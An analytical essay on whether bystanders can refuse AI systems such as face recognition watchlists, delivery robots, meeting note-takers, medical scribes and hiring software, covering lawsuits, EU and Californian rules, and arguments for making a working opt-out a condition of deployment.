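In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning all its customers' faces to find people whom courts had barred from its stores. The EU's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public, with exceptions that require a specific purpose and approval from a court or independent authority. The Metropolitan Police's routine operations in London would be very difficult to justify under those rules. Police in England and Wales have no equivalent statute and rely on general powers, data protection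 law and their own policies.

A sign disclosing face recognition costs a shop almost nothing and lets it keep scanning. It helps people who can shop elsewhere. If one of two grocers on a street posts a sign, customers can use the other, and the first may notice lost sales. If both post signs, customers must accept a scan or go without groceries. New York's sign law is better than no disclosure because it lets journalists and customers find out who scans, but a notice alone gives bystanders no way to shop there without being scanned.

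### Why opting out takes a photograph

The Do Not Call Registry works because callers know which number they are about to dial, whereas a face recognition camera can't identify people before it scans them. Suppose a shop has 1,000 visitors a day and a watchlist of 50 people, and 20 visitors ask it not to scan them. To recognize those 20 by their faces, the shop would still have to scan them.

For the shop to recognise these 20 people, each of them must supply a photograph. The system then scans all 1,000 visitors as before and compares each template with both lists. It can ignore a match with the bookkeeper, but by then it has already done what the bookkeeper asked it not to do. The shop also now holds 70 faces instead of 50. If poor light prevents a match, the refusal silently fails.

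Clearview AI has copied tens of billions of images from the public web and sells searches of them, mostly to police. Under a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it had to offer Illinois residents an opt-out form on which they upload a photo so that it can block their faceprint from its search results. Someone who objects to the company having images of their face must therefore send it another one and confirm that it shows them.

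Clearview has to keep a face template of anyone who asks to be blocked from its search results. Its software keeps collecting photos, and without a template to compare them with, it would add the same person again. Opting out can still be worthwhile, because a blocked face no longer comes up in searches. But the person has to trust Clearview not to use the photo they submitted for anything else, and has no way to check.

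A shop can remove part of the problem by immediately deleting every face template that doesn't match its watchlist. It then needs no list of people who refuse, and the bookkeeper gets the same treatment as everyone else without sending a photograph. For someone who mainly fears a permanent record of their movements, this is much better protection than an opt-out.

In a case that the campaigner Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police, the English High Court accepted in 2019 that scanning a face engages the right to privacy even if the police delete the data almost immediately. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the force's use of facial recognition was unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

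Deleting non-matches immediately also protects people only while they are off the watchlist. In 2022 the owner of Madison Square Garden in New York used face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it, including one who had come to a Christmas show with a child's scout troop. It did this by adding them to its watchlist, without changing the cameras. Shoppers can't see who is on a list, so a promise to delete non-matches needs an outside check on how names are added.

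An operator that wants to recognise only willing people can let everyone else avoid the scan. An airport, for example, can put a face scanner in one lane and a human officer in another, so that travellers can refuse without giving a photograph. A watchlist can't allow individual opt-outs, because the people it is meant to find would opt out. The choice is therefore whether a shop or police force may use a watchlist at all. Individuals can influence that choice as voters or customers, but they can't make it for themselves.

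### Delivery robots and driverless cars

Delivery robots are wheeled machines about the size of a large cool box that carry meals along the pavement and use cameras to steer. Pedestrians have no setting that keeps a robot out of their way. They can step aside or cross the road, which is a minor inconvenience for most people but a bigger one for a wheelchair user if the robot stops where the pavement narrows.

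Chicago authorised a pilot programme for delivery robots in 2022, and by late 2025 two companies, Coco and Serve Robotics, were operating there. In November 2025 Josh Robertson, a resident, started a petition asking the city to suspend the programme until it released data on safety and accessibility. Thousands of people signed. The petition's supporters complained of collisions and of having to give way on pavements meant for walking, while the companies argued that the robots replace car trips and yield to pedestrians.

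Chicago's council members have considerable influence over what happens in their own wards. Daniel La Spata of the 1st Ward surveyed residents about letting the robots expand there. More than four in five of the roughly 500 who replied were opposed, and he then declined to allow the expansion. People who feel strongly are the most likely to answer such a survey, so it does not show what the whole ward of about 55,000 people thinks.

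La Spata's decision protected everyone in the ward, but it also took the service away from residents who wanted it. Residents who work downtown may still encounter the robots every lunchtime. Visitors to the ward use the same pavements but have no vote there.

Driverless taxis raise the same issue with heavier vehicles, and cities often have less say over them. In California, state agencies issue the permits, so a resident who wants fewer of these cars must persuade regulators who answer to the whole state. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials had objected after cars blocked traffic and got in the way of fire crews.

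## AI note-takers and automated management at work

AI systems now record or assess people in meetings, medical appointments and jobs. Leaving any of these is much harder than crossing the road to avoid a delivery robot.

### What happens to a guest's voice

Otter and Fireflies make AI note-takers that join video meetings as an extra participant once one person has installed them. Everyone else in the meeting is a bystander. When a participant uses Otter, the software sends the audio to the company's servers as people speak, and the servers transcribe it. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), people suing Otter say it also takes screenshots and makes voiceprints, which are numerical descriptions of a voice, to recognise the same speakers in later meetings.

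Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, sued after another participant's Otter note-taker transcribed a February 2025 Zoom call. In his complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), he alleges that guests learn little about the process. No court has yet tried the claims.

| Stage | What a guest learns | What a guest can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | Nothing, unless the user has switched on an email notice | Nothing without the notice |
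| Capture and transcript | The note-taker appears as a participant | Ask the host to remove it, stay silent or leave |
| Storage | Nothing in the meeting; Otter's privacy policy sets no fixed period | Ask the user or Otter to delete the record |
| Training | Nothing in the meeting; the policy discloses it | Nothing in the meeting |

Otter asks the host for permission if the host is not a customer, but it does not ask anyone else. If the host has linked a calendar to Otter, the note-taker may join without asking anybody. The company trains its speech recognition on recordings stripped of identifying details and on transcripts that may still contain personal information. Its privacy policy tells account holders to get any necessary permission from colleagues and friends, so a guest's protection depends on whether the account holder has read the policy and acted on it.

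The person who installed an AI note-taker may not be in the meeting. Otter can join meetings that its user has declined, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026). Otter keeps what it has already captured even if a company's administrator later cuts off its access.

Guests can see Otter on the screen, but they can't see Granola, which takes the sound directly from its user's computer. A lawsuit filed in July 2026 quotes the company's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola says that it doesn't save audio. It offers a chat message and a video watermark to alert others, but both are off by default. On its free and business plans, it also uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the user objects. Guests have no account in which to object, as Bleicher and Landis (2026) point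 out in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*. Granola acknowledges that it can't extract data from a finished model, so even a user who objects can't undo earlier training. Kane takes medical research as the model of informed consent because participants can usually withdraw at any time, but guests can't fully withdraw words that have been used in training.

If the bookkeeper leaves the meeting, the note-taker keeps what they already said and goes on recording what others say about them. They give up less by asking for its removal, but everyone present sees who asked. Senior people can do this easily. Corporate lawyers have begun ejecting note-takers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). A junior employee may reasonably decide that asking isn't worth irritating a manager who likes the summaries.

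Software makers can make it easier to refuse a note-taker. According to Brewer's complaint, a competitor, Read.ai, lets any participant stop the recording, including people without an account. It would be better still if the invitation let anyone switch off the note-taker anonymously. The bookkeeper could then refuse without confronting the manager, although in a meeting of three people the manager could probably guess who had done it.

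### Who has to agree to a recording

US federal law and most states allow a recording if one party to the conversation agrees, so the colleague who installed the note-taker can consent for the whole meeting. About a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, require everyone's consent for at least some private conversations. In 2006 California's Supreme Court applied the state's rule to brokers in Georgia who had recorded calls with Californian clients, so having one Californian in a meeting can mean that recording it requires everyone's consent.

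An all-party rule protects people from secret recording but doesn't guarantee them an unrecorded conversation. The California court explained that callers who hear a clear warning and don't want to take part can end the call. People who stay after the warning have usually consented. The rule therefore helps a customer who can phone another broker much more than an employee whose manager expects them to attend a meeting.

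Under the federal one-party rule, one person's consent also does not count if the purpose of the recording is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Barnes & Thornburg expect people suing note-taking companies to have difficulty using this exception, because the federal appeals court covering California requires a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself.

Lawyers take these cases because of the possible damages. O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* lists damages of $10,000 per violation or $100 a day, whichever is greater, under federal law, and $5,000 per violation under California law. The minimum for an illegal robocall is $500.

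### The lawsuits against Otter and Fireflies

Brewer's case and three others against Otter became a single proposed class action in California. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims proceed under federal wiretap law, California's wiretap law and Illinois's biometric privacy law. Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). O'Connell adds that the invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff whose call was with a medical provider. Other plaintiffs had described their calls only as "sensitive".

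Otter argued that it could not be an eavesdropper because it was a tool its customer used, like a tape recorder. The judge found it plausible that Otter was a separate listener because, according to the plaintiffs, it kept the conversations and used them to develop its own products (Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026)). The ruling does not establish that Otter broke the law. If other courts adopt the reasoning, a company that never trains on meetings would have a stronger defence. Companies would then have a reason to leave guests' words out of training, but the transcripts would still include them.

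Courts disagree on how wiretap law applies to AI that listens to conversations. A federal judge dismissed a wiretap claim against the dental company Heartland Dental in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), while another had let a California claim against the call-analysis company Invoca proceed two months earlier. In July 2026 a judge also dismissed a complaint about Google's AI features in Gmail and its meeting software, partly because the plaintiffs could switch the features off and so didn't need a court order. That argument would be harder to use against guests in an Otter meeting, who have no such setting.

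Fireflies faces a narrower claim, about voiceprints, in *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2025). Katelin Cruz says she attended an Illinois community organisation's online meeting on 18 November 2025, and that a participant switched on Fireflies through the organisation's account. The company advertises that it can tell speakers apart, so Cruz argues that it must have made a voiceprint of her without the written consent that Illinois requires. She also argues that it published no schedule for deleting voiceprints.

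Whether Fireflies makes voiceprints in the legal sense is a question of fact. Software has to compare voices to label them "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", but it can discard the comparison when the meeting ends. If it instead stored a template to recognise Cruz in her next meeting, that template would resemble the face templates that the Illinois law covers. A second Illinois plaintiff sued in March 2026, and a separate case was pending in California. As of 12 August, no court had decided whether Fireflies broke the law.

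Refusing to admit an extra participant won't help if the note-taker is part of the meeting software. In September 2026 a lawsuit made similar voiceprint claims about Zoom's built-in AI Companion (Richards, 2026, *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent*).

### AI scribes in the clinic

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The doctor is the user and the clinic is the operator, while the patient came for treatment. Scribes can benefit patients, since a doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient.

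Some doctors explain the AI scribe aloud at the start of the visit and ask for consent, while a clinic may put a line in a registration form. If a patient refuses, the doctor writes or types the notes, as before. In a randomised trial of 238 doctors at UCLA Health, published in 2025, one of the two scribes tested cut the time spent writing notes by about 10 per cent compared with usual practice, and the other made no clear difference. This suggests that a clinic can accept quite a few refusals without losing much time. The patient's main burden is social, because they must turn down a request from someone whose goodwill they need, minutes before an examination.

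How much a doctor explains can affect whether patients agree to an AI scribe. Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, asked 103 patients whether they would agree to one. With a basic description, 81.6 per cent said yes. When the description included the AI's features, how it stored data and which companies were involved, 55.3 per cent did. At those rates, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about four refusals with the basic description and nine with the detailed one. This was a survey, and more patients might agree with a doctor waiting for a reply. Still, the drop suggests many patients who agree after a one-sentence explanation would refuse if they knew more.

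Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, in November 2025, saying that nobody had asked his permission before a clinic used Abridge's AI note-taking app at his appointment that July. According to KPBS (2025), the lawsuit claims that the app sent the audio to Abridge's servers, where the company's employees could review it, and that Saucedo found out only by reading his medical notes. The notes included a statement that he had been told about the recording and had "consented", which he denies. The complaint alleges that Abridge inserts such statements automatically.

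If Saucedo is right that the software writes "consented" for every visit, this does more damage than a missing form would. A clinic might notice a missing form, but it would have no reason to check records that look compliant. Saucedo wants the court to approve a class action, award damages and have his records amended. Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation. Elsewhere in San Diego, UC San Diego Health and Kaiser said they require consent, while Scripps would not say whether it does, according to JAM'N 95.7's *A.I. In The Exam Room?* (2026).

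Similar lawsuits followed in 2026, all involving Abridge:

- In April, patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in California, as TechTarget reported.
- By November, Allegheny Health Network in Pittsburgh faced a claim under Pennsylvania's all-party law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*).
- Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio faced a claim that it let Abridge take recordings away to improve its products (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

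Ohio requires only one party's consent to a recording, so the Dayton case may depend more on what Abridge did with the conversations than on whether anyone asked the families.

Patients may not be able to check the AI's notes against the recording. In one of the first rulings on the subject, a judge in Washington state decided that patients have no right to the audio because it serves an administrative purpose, like a doctor's handwritten notes (American Medical Association, *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*). Under that reasoning, a patient can read the AI's notes and ask for a correction, but the clinic decides who hears the recording.

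Refusing is harder in mental health care, where providers are also increasingly recording visits, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). A patient who dislikes a clinic's recording policy could find another therapist, but would have to start again with someone who doesn't know them. Patients who stay may say less, and neither the clinic nor a court would notice.

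### Why consent to an employer may not be free

Under EU data protection law, consent is valid only if people can refuse without suffering for it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers this unlikely at work because employees depend on their employer and will fear the consequences of refusing. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* therefore treat employees' consent as a problematic basis for most uses of their data, such as monitoring by workplace cameras. The same reasoning covers job applicants, who depend on the employer's decision even more directly.

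The guidelines also give an example in which employees can consent freely. A film crew wants to film part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there for their consent. Those who refuse are not penalized and get equivalent desks elsewhere until the filming ends. By the same standard, a bookkeeper's consent to an AI note-taker would be free if the meeting could go ahead just as well without the recording and nobody held a refusal against them.

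Regulators have acted on this view. In 2019 Greece's data protection authority fined the accounting firm PwC €150,000, partly for relying on its employees' consent when that was the wrong legal basis. In 2024 the UK's Information Commissioner ordered Serco Leisure, which runs sports centres, to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the working hours of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. Serco had not proactively offered them an alternative such as a swipe card, and had presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid.

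When consent is ruled out as a legal basis for monitoring employees, an employer can still rely on another, such as its legitimate interests, if the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Employees then have only a qualified right to object. EU law bans a few uses even if both employer and employee agree to them. Since February 2025, for example, the AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

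### Workers and applicants whom software assesses

The same lack of choice applies to software that assigns tasks, measures speed or ranks candidates. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers, published in 2025, 90 per cent of those in the United States said their firm used at least one such tool. The average was 79 per cent in four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. The survey's definition was broad, and some of these tools do little more than collect figures.

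Amazon's French warehouses show why an individual opt-out may be meaningless. Workers recorded each item with a handheld scanner, and the software flagged anyone who scanned an item within 1.25 seconds of the previous one or stopped scanning for ten minutes. Workers could not have refused the scanner and kept their jobs, because the work required it. France's data protection authority fined the company in 2023 for excessive monitoring.

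Job applicants can't easily avoid screening software when many employers use the same supplier. Derek Mobley says that more than 100 employers that used Workday's software rejected him. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 a federal judge let other applicants over 40 join his age discrimination claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates. To avoid the software, an applicant would have to find out which employers use it and give up every job they advertise.

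Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use software to screen candidates to publish a yearly bias audit and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance, but the employers do not have to offer another way to apply. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The law lets employers decide whether their software influences hiring enough to be covered, so outsiders can't tell how many of the employers without them were breaking the law.

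### California's right to opt out

California's rules on automated decisions offer workers more than a notice, at least on paper. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and employers already using automated systems for important decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover hiring, pay, the allocation of work, promotion and dismissal, for contractors as well as employees. They apply only to businesses covered by the CCPA, so many small employers are exempt.

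An employer must explain the system before using it and offer at least two ways to opt out. If a worker opts out after processing has started, the employer has 15 business days to stop. These rules have large exceptions.

| Decision | When the employer need not offer an opt-out |
|---|---|
| Hiring | It uses the system only to assess ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate |
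| Allocating work or setting pay | It uses the system only for that, and the system meets the same conditions |
| Any of these decisions, including promotion and dismissal | It lets the person appeal to a human who can overturn the decision |

The rules also apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They don't cover decisions by a manager who understands a score, considers it along with other information and has the authority to reject it. This encourages employers to involve people, which has some value, but an outsider will struggle to tell whether a manager weighs the score or approves it every time.

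Suppose a bookkeeper applies for a job and software rejects the application after an online accounting test. If the test is sound, the employer can use the hiring exception and owes the bookkeeper neither an opt-out nor an appeal, though the bookkeeper can still ask how the system reached its result. But if software selects an employee for dismissal, the employer must offer either an opt-out beforehand or an appeal afterwards. Most employers will probably choose the appeal because it lets them keep the same process for everyone, so workers will have to contest a decision that has already been made.

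### How many people decline

The best evidence comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Of the applicants who could choose, 78 per cent picked the AI and 22 per cent declined it. About 5 per cent of those interviewed by the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine.

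Opinion polls suggest much more resistance. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, 66 per cent said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. The two results are hard to compare because Pew asked Americans about AI in the decision itself, years earlier, while the applicants in the Philippines already wanted the job and could often have the AI interview sooner. The experiment also does not include people who would never apply to such an employer.

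The experiment weakens the claim that everyone would refuse AI if they could, though more than one applicant in five chose the human when given the option. The 5 per cent who walked out understate the dislike of AI, because walking out could mean losing the job. An employer that offers no alternative and sees few people leave therefore learns little about how many would have preferred one.

### Refusing together

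German law moves much of the decision about workplace monitoring from the individual to the workforce. Employees in a workplace with at least five eligible staff can elect a works council to represent them to management. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets this to cover any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An employer would therefore normally need the council's agreement to introduce a note-taker that records who said what.

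If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The council usually can't veto a system permanently, but it can delay it and bargain over details such as who reads the transcripts, when the company deletes them and whether managers may use them in appraisals. Since 2021 the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary when a council has to assess AI, so the employer must pay for one. Employees don't need to notice the system, read a policy or identify themselves as objectors.

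Works councils have limited control over AI tools at work. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. A council might likewise have no control over a note-taker that a colleague installs privately, unless the company gets the transcripts. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a council, but these are mostly larger ones and employ about two-fifths of workers.

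American workers have to win comparable rights in a contract. Video game performers in the union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI, and approved a new agreement a year later with 95 per cent of the vote. Companies must now get a performer's informed consent before making a digital replica of their voice or likeness, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike. An actor who refused a replica on their own could lose the part to someone more willing. The contract makes refusal safer because the company must ask everyone it hires under it.

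About one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and a studio can avoid a union contract by hiring performers it doesn't cover. Collective agreements also bind people who want the technology, such as a hard-of-hearing employee who relies on live transcripts, so a good agreement needs exceptions. A works council can negotiate rules for a bookkeeper and a colleague, but it doesn't represent the client on the same call.

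## Should a working opt-out be a condition of deployment?

The client on that call has no vote in the bookkeeper's workplace and no account with the company that makes the note-taker. A legislature could protect them both by making a working opt-out a condition of deployment. Under this proposal, an operator could not use an AI system that contacts, records or assesses bystanders unless it met four conditions:

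- Bystanders can notice the system before it acts on them, or at the latest as it does.
- They can refuse in one step, without opening an account or giving more information than the refusal needs.
- Refusing does not cost them an essential service, such as medical care, a job, schooling or a food shop.
- The operator honours the refusal, and someone independent of the operator checks that it does.

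The operator would have to meet these conditions before launch. California regulators, by contrast, have usually found broken opt-outs on websites that had been running for years.

| Condition | What it would mean for a note-taker | Closest existing EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | It announces itself to everyone, including latecomers, before it captures their speech | Article 50 of the AI Act, for systems that interact with people |
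| One-step refusal | Any participant can press a button to stop it | Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which often requires reasons |
| Essential services kept | The meeting continues, and nobody holds the refusal against the person | Article 22 of the GDPR, for serious decisions that software makes alone |
| Honoured and checked | The recording stops, and an outside tester confirms it | Regulators can investigate, but no general rule requires a test before launch |

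### What Article 50 covers

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2 December 2027, but it kept the August date for Article 50, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The only grace period, for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content from systems already on the market, ended on 2 December 2026.

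Companies that provide conversational AI systems must build them so that people learn at the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The rule requires the most of AI agents. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) interprets the duty to mean that an agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people must design it to identify itself whenever an interaction is reasonably likely. Someone in Shambaugh's position would then know whom to complain to. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and someone who runs an agent on their own computer may be able to remove the disclosure.

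Article 50's duty to disclose an AI interaction leaves out many of the systems that affect bystanders:

- It covers only systems capable of a two-way exchange. The Commission excludes face recognition gates that passively collect data, and the same reasoning would exclude a note-taker that only transcribes.
- It does not cover an AI that suggests replies to a human employee, who then speaks to the customer.
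- It does not cover systems that researchers build and use solely for science. The Commission's example is an experiment on whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one. An experiment like the one on Reddit might therefore escape the duty, though research ethics rules would still apply.

People who use AI for purely personal purposes are also exempt from the separate duty to label deepfakes.

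Article 50 also gives people no right to refuse. The human rights lawyer Yuval Shany, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, argues that knowing you are dealing with an AI may be meaningless if you can do nothing about it. This is true of a job interview, where someone who leaves may lose the job, but too strong for a phone call, since a person who learns that the caller is a machine can hang up without feeling rude.

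### What the GDPR adds

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to certain uses of their personal data. If someone objects to direct marketing, the company must stop using their data for it, without exception. The bookkeeper could use this right to get a personal mobile number off an energy seller's list.

For most other uses, the right is weaker. It applies when the organisation relies on its own "legitimate interests" or on a public task. The person must explain why their particular situation justifies the objection, and the organisation can refuse if it shows compelling reasons that outweigh theirs. The organisation normally has a month to respond.

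People also have to know that an organisation holds their data. The GDPR requires a company that gets someone's data from another source to tell that person, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. An AI developer that has copied millions of web pages can plausibly claim this exception, so many bystanders never hear from the companies they might want to object to.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

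In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 in favour of a bystander who had been refused a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender a score predicting whether they would repay. The court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily, so SCHUFA could not avoid the rule just because the lender had the final say.

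Most unwanted contact falls outside Article 22 because a sales call or a stranger's photograph rarely has a serious enough effect. Spain's data protection authority also thinks that not every task an AI agent performs counts as an automated decision, according to *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* by the law firm Freshfields.

EU governments are negotiating changes to the GDPR. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) complained that the Commission's proposal would weaken Article 22 by moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft of the governments' own text dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

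On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus. The privacy campaign group noyb objects to a new article on AI in that text. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that companies could presume an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, even data about people who had never been their customers. The Article 21 right to object would remain, but if noyb is right, bystanders would have to discover this opt-out and justify using it themselves. That is much weaker than the proposed requirement. The change is not yet law because the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

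### Laws that promise a human

The third condition often means offering a person in place of the machine. In October 2022 the Biden White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that included the principle "You should be able to opt out, where appropriate" and called for access to a person who could fix problems. The Blueprint never became law, and Shany describes it as abandoned.

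Several later measures are more specific:

- Under an EU directive that has applied since June 2026, consumers who buy financial services online can ask for a human if the seller uses a chatbot.
- Spain passed a law in December 2025 that requires large companies and providers of basic services to put customers through to a person on request.
- In the United States, a Senate bill introduced in July 2025, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would make call centres disclose the use of AI and transfer callers to a human who asked for one.

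All three protect customers, who have already chosen to deal with the company. At most, they give someone who gets an unsolicited call from the company's AI a better way to complain afterwards.

British law has moved the other way on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, provided they tell people and let them contest the result with a human reviewer. British organisations can therefore decide first and handle objections later, like Californian employers that choose the appeal route.

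### The argument from autonomy and dignity

Shany makes the most developed case for letting people refuse AI. Someone who decides another person's fate stands above them, so when a machine decides, some people will feel that it outranks them. They also cannot appeal to its sympathy, because it has none. The machine may treat them as data points and judge them by the group they resemble. A right to insist on a human would therefore protect their standing as a person, even when the machine's decision was accurate.

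The white paper *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025) extends this from decisions to sensitive interactions such as therapy, teaching and care for the elderly. Nobody should have to accept these from AI alone if they object.

Many people would rather deal with AI, as Shany accepts. A patient may find it easier to tell a chatbot about their drinking than to tell a doctor. This is a reason not to ban AI from such settings, but it is not a reason against an opt-out, which lets patients choose either one.

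The argument also covers only important contacts. Shany excludes trivial ones, such as film recommendations, and accepts that not every preference deserves to become a right. A recorded sales pitch does little to threaten anyone's dignity. To cover cold calls and camera glasses, the proposal needs the more modest argument that operators should not take up people's time or capture their voices or faces without letting them say no.

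But humans also make cold calls and film in the street, and the law does not generally let bystanders veto either. Shany answers that AI changes the scope, speed and scale of an activity, so society may need stronger reasons to allow a machine to do what it allows a person to do. This is convincing for phone calls, because a human caller uses a minute of their own time for every minute they take from someone else, whereas one operator can run a thousand synthetic callers at once. It is less convincing for a tourist's photographs, which hardly change if the camera is in a pair of glasses, unless software also identifies the people photographed.

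### What surveys show

Shany writes that a new human right needs broad political support, which a right to human interaction does not yet have. But polls show wide sympathy for something like it. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults whether they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives or were comfortable with the control they had. About 61 per cent wanted more.

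More control could mean many things, including a better settings page. In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, surveyed about 4,100 adults on a question closer to the proposal. Although face recognition worries many people, only 46 per cent thought the public should be able to consent to it or opt out. Among people from ethnic minorities, the figure was 56 per cent.

In December 2023, the consultancy Gartner asked 5,728 customers about AI in customer service, and 64 per cent said they would prefer companies not to use it. This measures what people would like if there were no trade-off. In the Philippine hiring experiment, where a human interview could mean a longer wait, most applicants who had a choice picked the AI. None of these surveys described the full requirement or mentioned any drawbacks, so a legislature cannot tell from them how many people would support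 it if it meant longer queues or higher bills.

### Why an opt-out may ask too much

In a 2013 article, the American law professor Daniel Solove criticised laws that rely on people to protect their own privacy, an approach he calls privacy self-management. People rarely read privacy notices, and those who do may lack the background to judge the risks. Even a well-informed person has too many organisations to deal with. He also argues that the harm often comes from combining pieces of information, so nobody can judge it when making each choice.

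Suppose the choir's website shows that the bookkeeper sings on Thursdays, a note-taker transcribes the bookkeeper's remark about living alone, and a recipe page mentions the neighbourhood. Even if each operator offered a perfect one-step opt-out, the bookkeeper might reasonably use none of them, because each fact seems harmless on its own. But a burglar could combine the three facts to work out when the bookkeeper's house will be empty.

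Kane describes health studies in which software uses people's location, call logs and screen time to predict mental health conditions. Researchers must explain the risks to participants even though how the software reaches its predictions is largely opaque. Someone outside the study whose number appears in those call logs has even less chance of understanding what it might reveal.

One-step refusals also add up. Someone who encounters 50 systems a day and takes ten seconds to refuse each one spends more than eight minutes a day, or about 51 hours a year, refusing. A single setting that covered every system would remove most of this burden. Browser signals are already meant to work that way, but at the last count only about half of the sites tested recorded the refusal.

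One conclusion critics can draw from Solove's analysis is that operators should have to ask for people's consent first. But consent requests also take time, as Europe's cookie banners show, and most people have as little information when they click "accept" as when they ignore an opt-out. Solove warns that consent can legitimise almost anything, and in later work he proposes treating it as a weak permission that leaves companies with continuing duties towards the person.

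The other conclusion is that some uses should be banned. Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, an American lawyer and a philosopher, favour a ban on face surveillance because they argue that people cannot foresee how it will affect them or society, and so cannot validly consent to it. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI, including the untargeted copying of faces from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases. Such a ban protects people without requiring them to find an opt-out form or upload a photograph.

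Solove also sees a dilemma in bans, because they take choices away from people who want the banned thing. The fall in serious harmful behaviour during the New Zealand supermarket trial suggests this loss can be real. A ban is still easier to justify for systems that people cannot refuse anyway. If shoppers have no practical choice about a watchlist, banning it takes no choice from them, although it does take one from the shop and its staff.

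### What the requirement would cost

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in 2020 against a general right to a human decision. Human decisions can also be biased, inconsistent and hard to explain, so a person who opts out of a machine decision may get a worse one. Huq would rather give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. This is a serious objection to any rule that assumes a human is the safer option, but it doesn't rule out an opt-out. People can weigh the machine's accuracy against other things they care about, and the operator can tell them if the machine is better.

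Human alternatives also cost money. Suppose a company's AI answers 10,000 calls a day, each lasting six minutes. If 22 per cent of callers ask for a person, as in the Philippine experiment, the company needs 220 hours of staff time a day, or about 30 full-time employees. All its customers will probably pay for them, including those who were happy with the AI. This cost is a good reason to limit the third condition to essential services. It is hardly a concern for unsolicited contact, because a company saves money when it drops someone from its call list.

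Some of the burden falls on small operators. Badii points out that anyone who receives a refusal signal has to work out whether a use is permitted. Large platforms have lawyers for this, but an open-source developer may give up. Badii also gives the example of an organisation that blocks all AI systems from a digital dictionary that could help preserve a language. The proposed requirement protects people whom a system contacts, records or assesses, so a carefully drafted version would not cover a dictionary. A law that also covered websites would need exceptions for research and archives.

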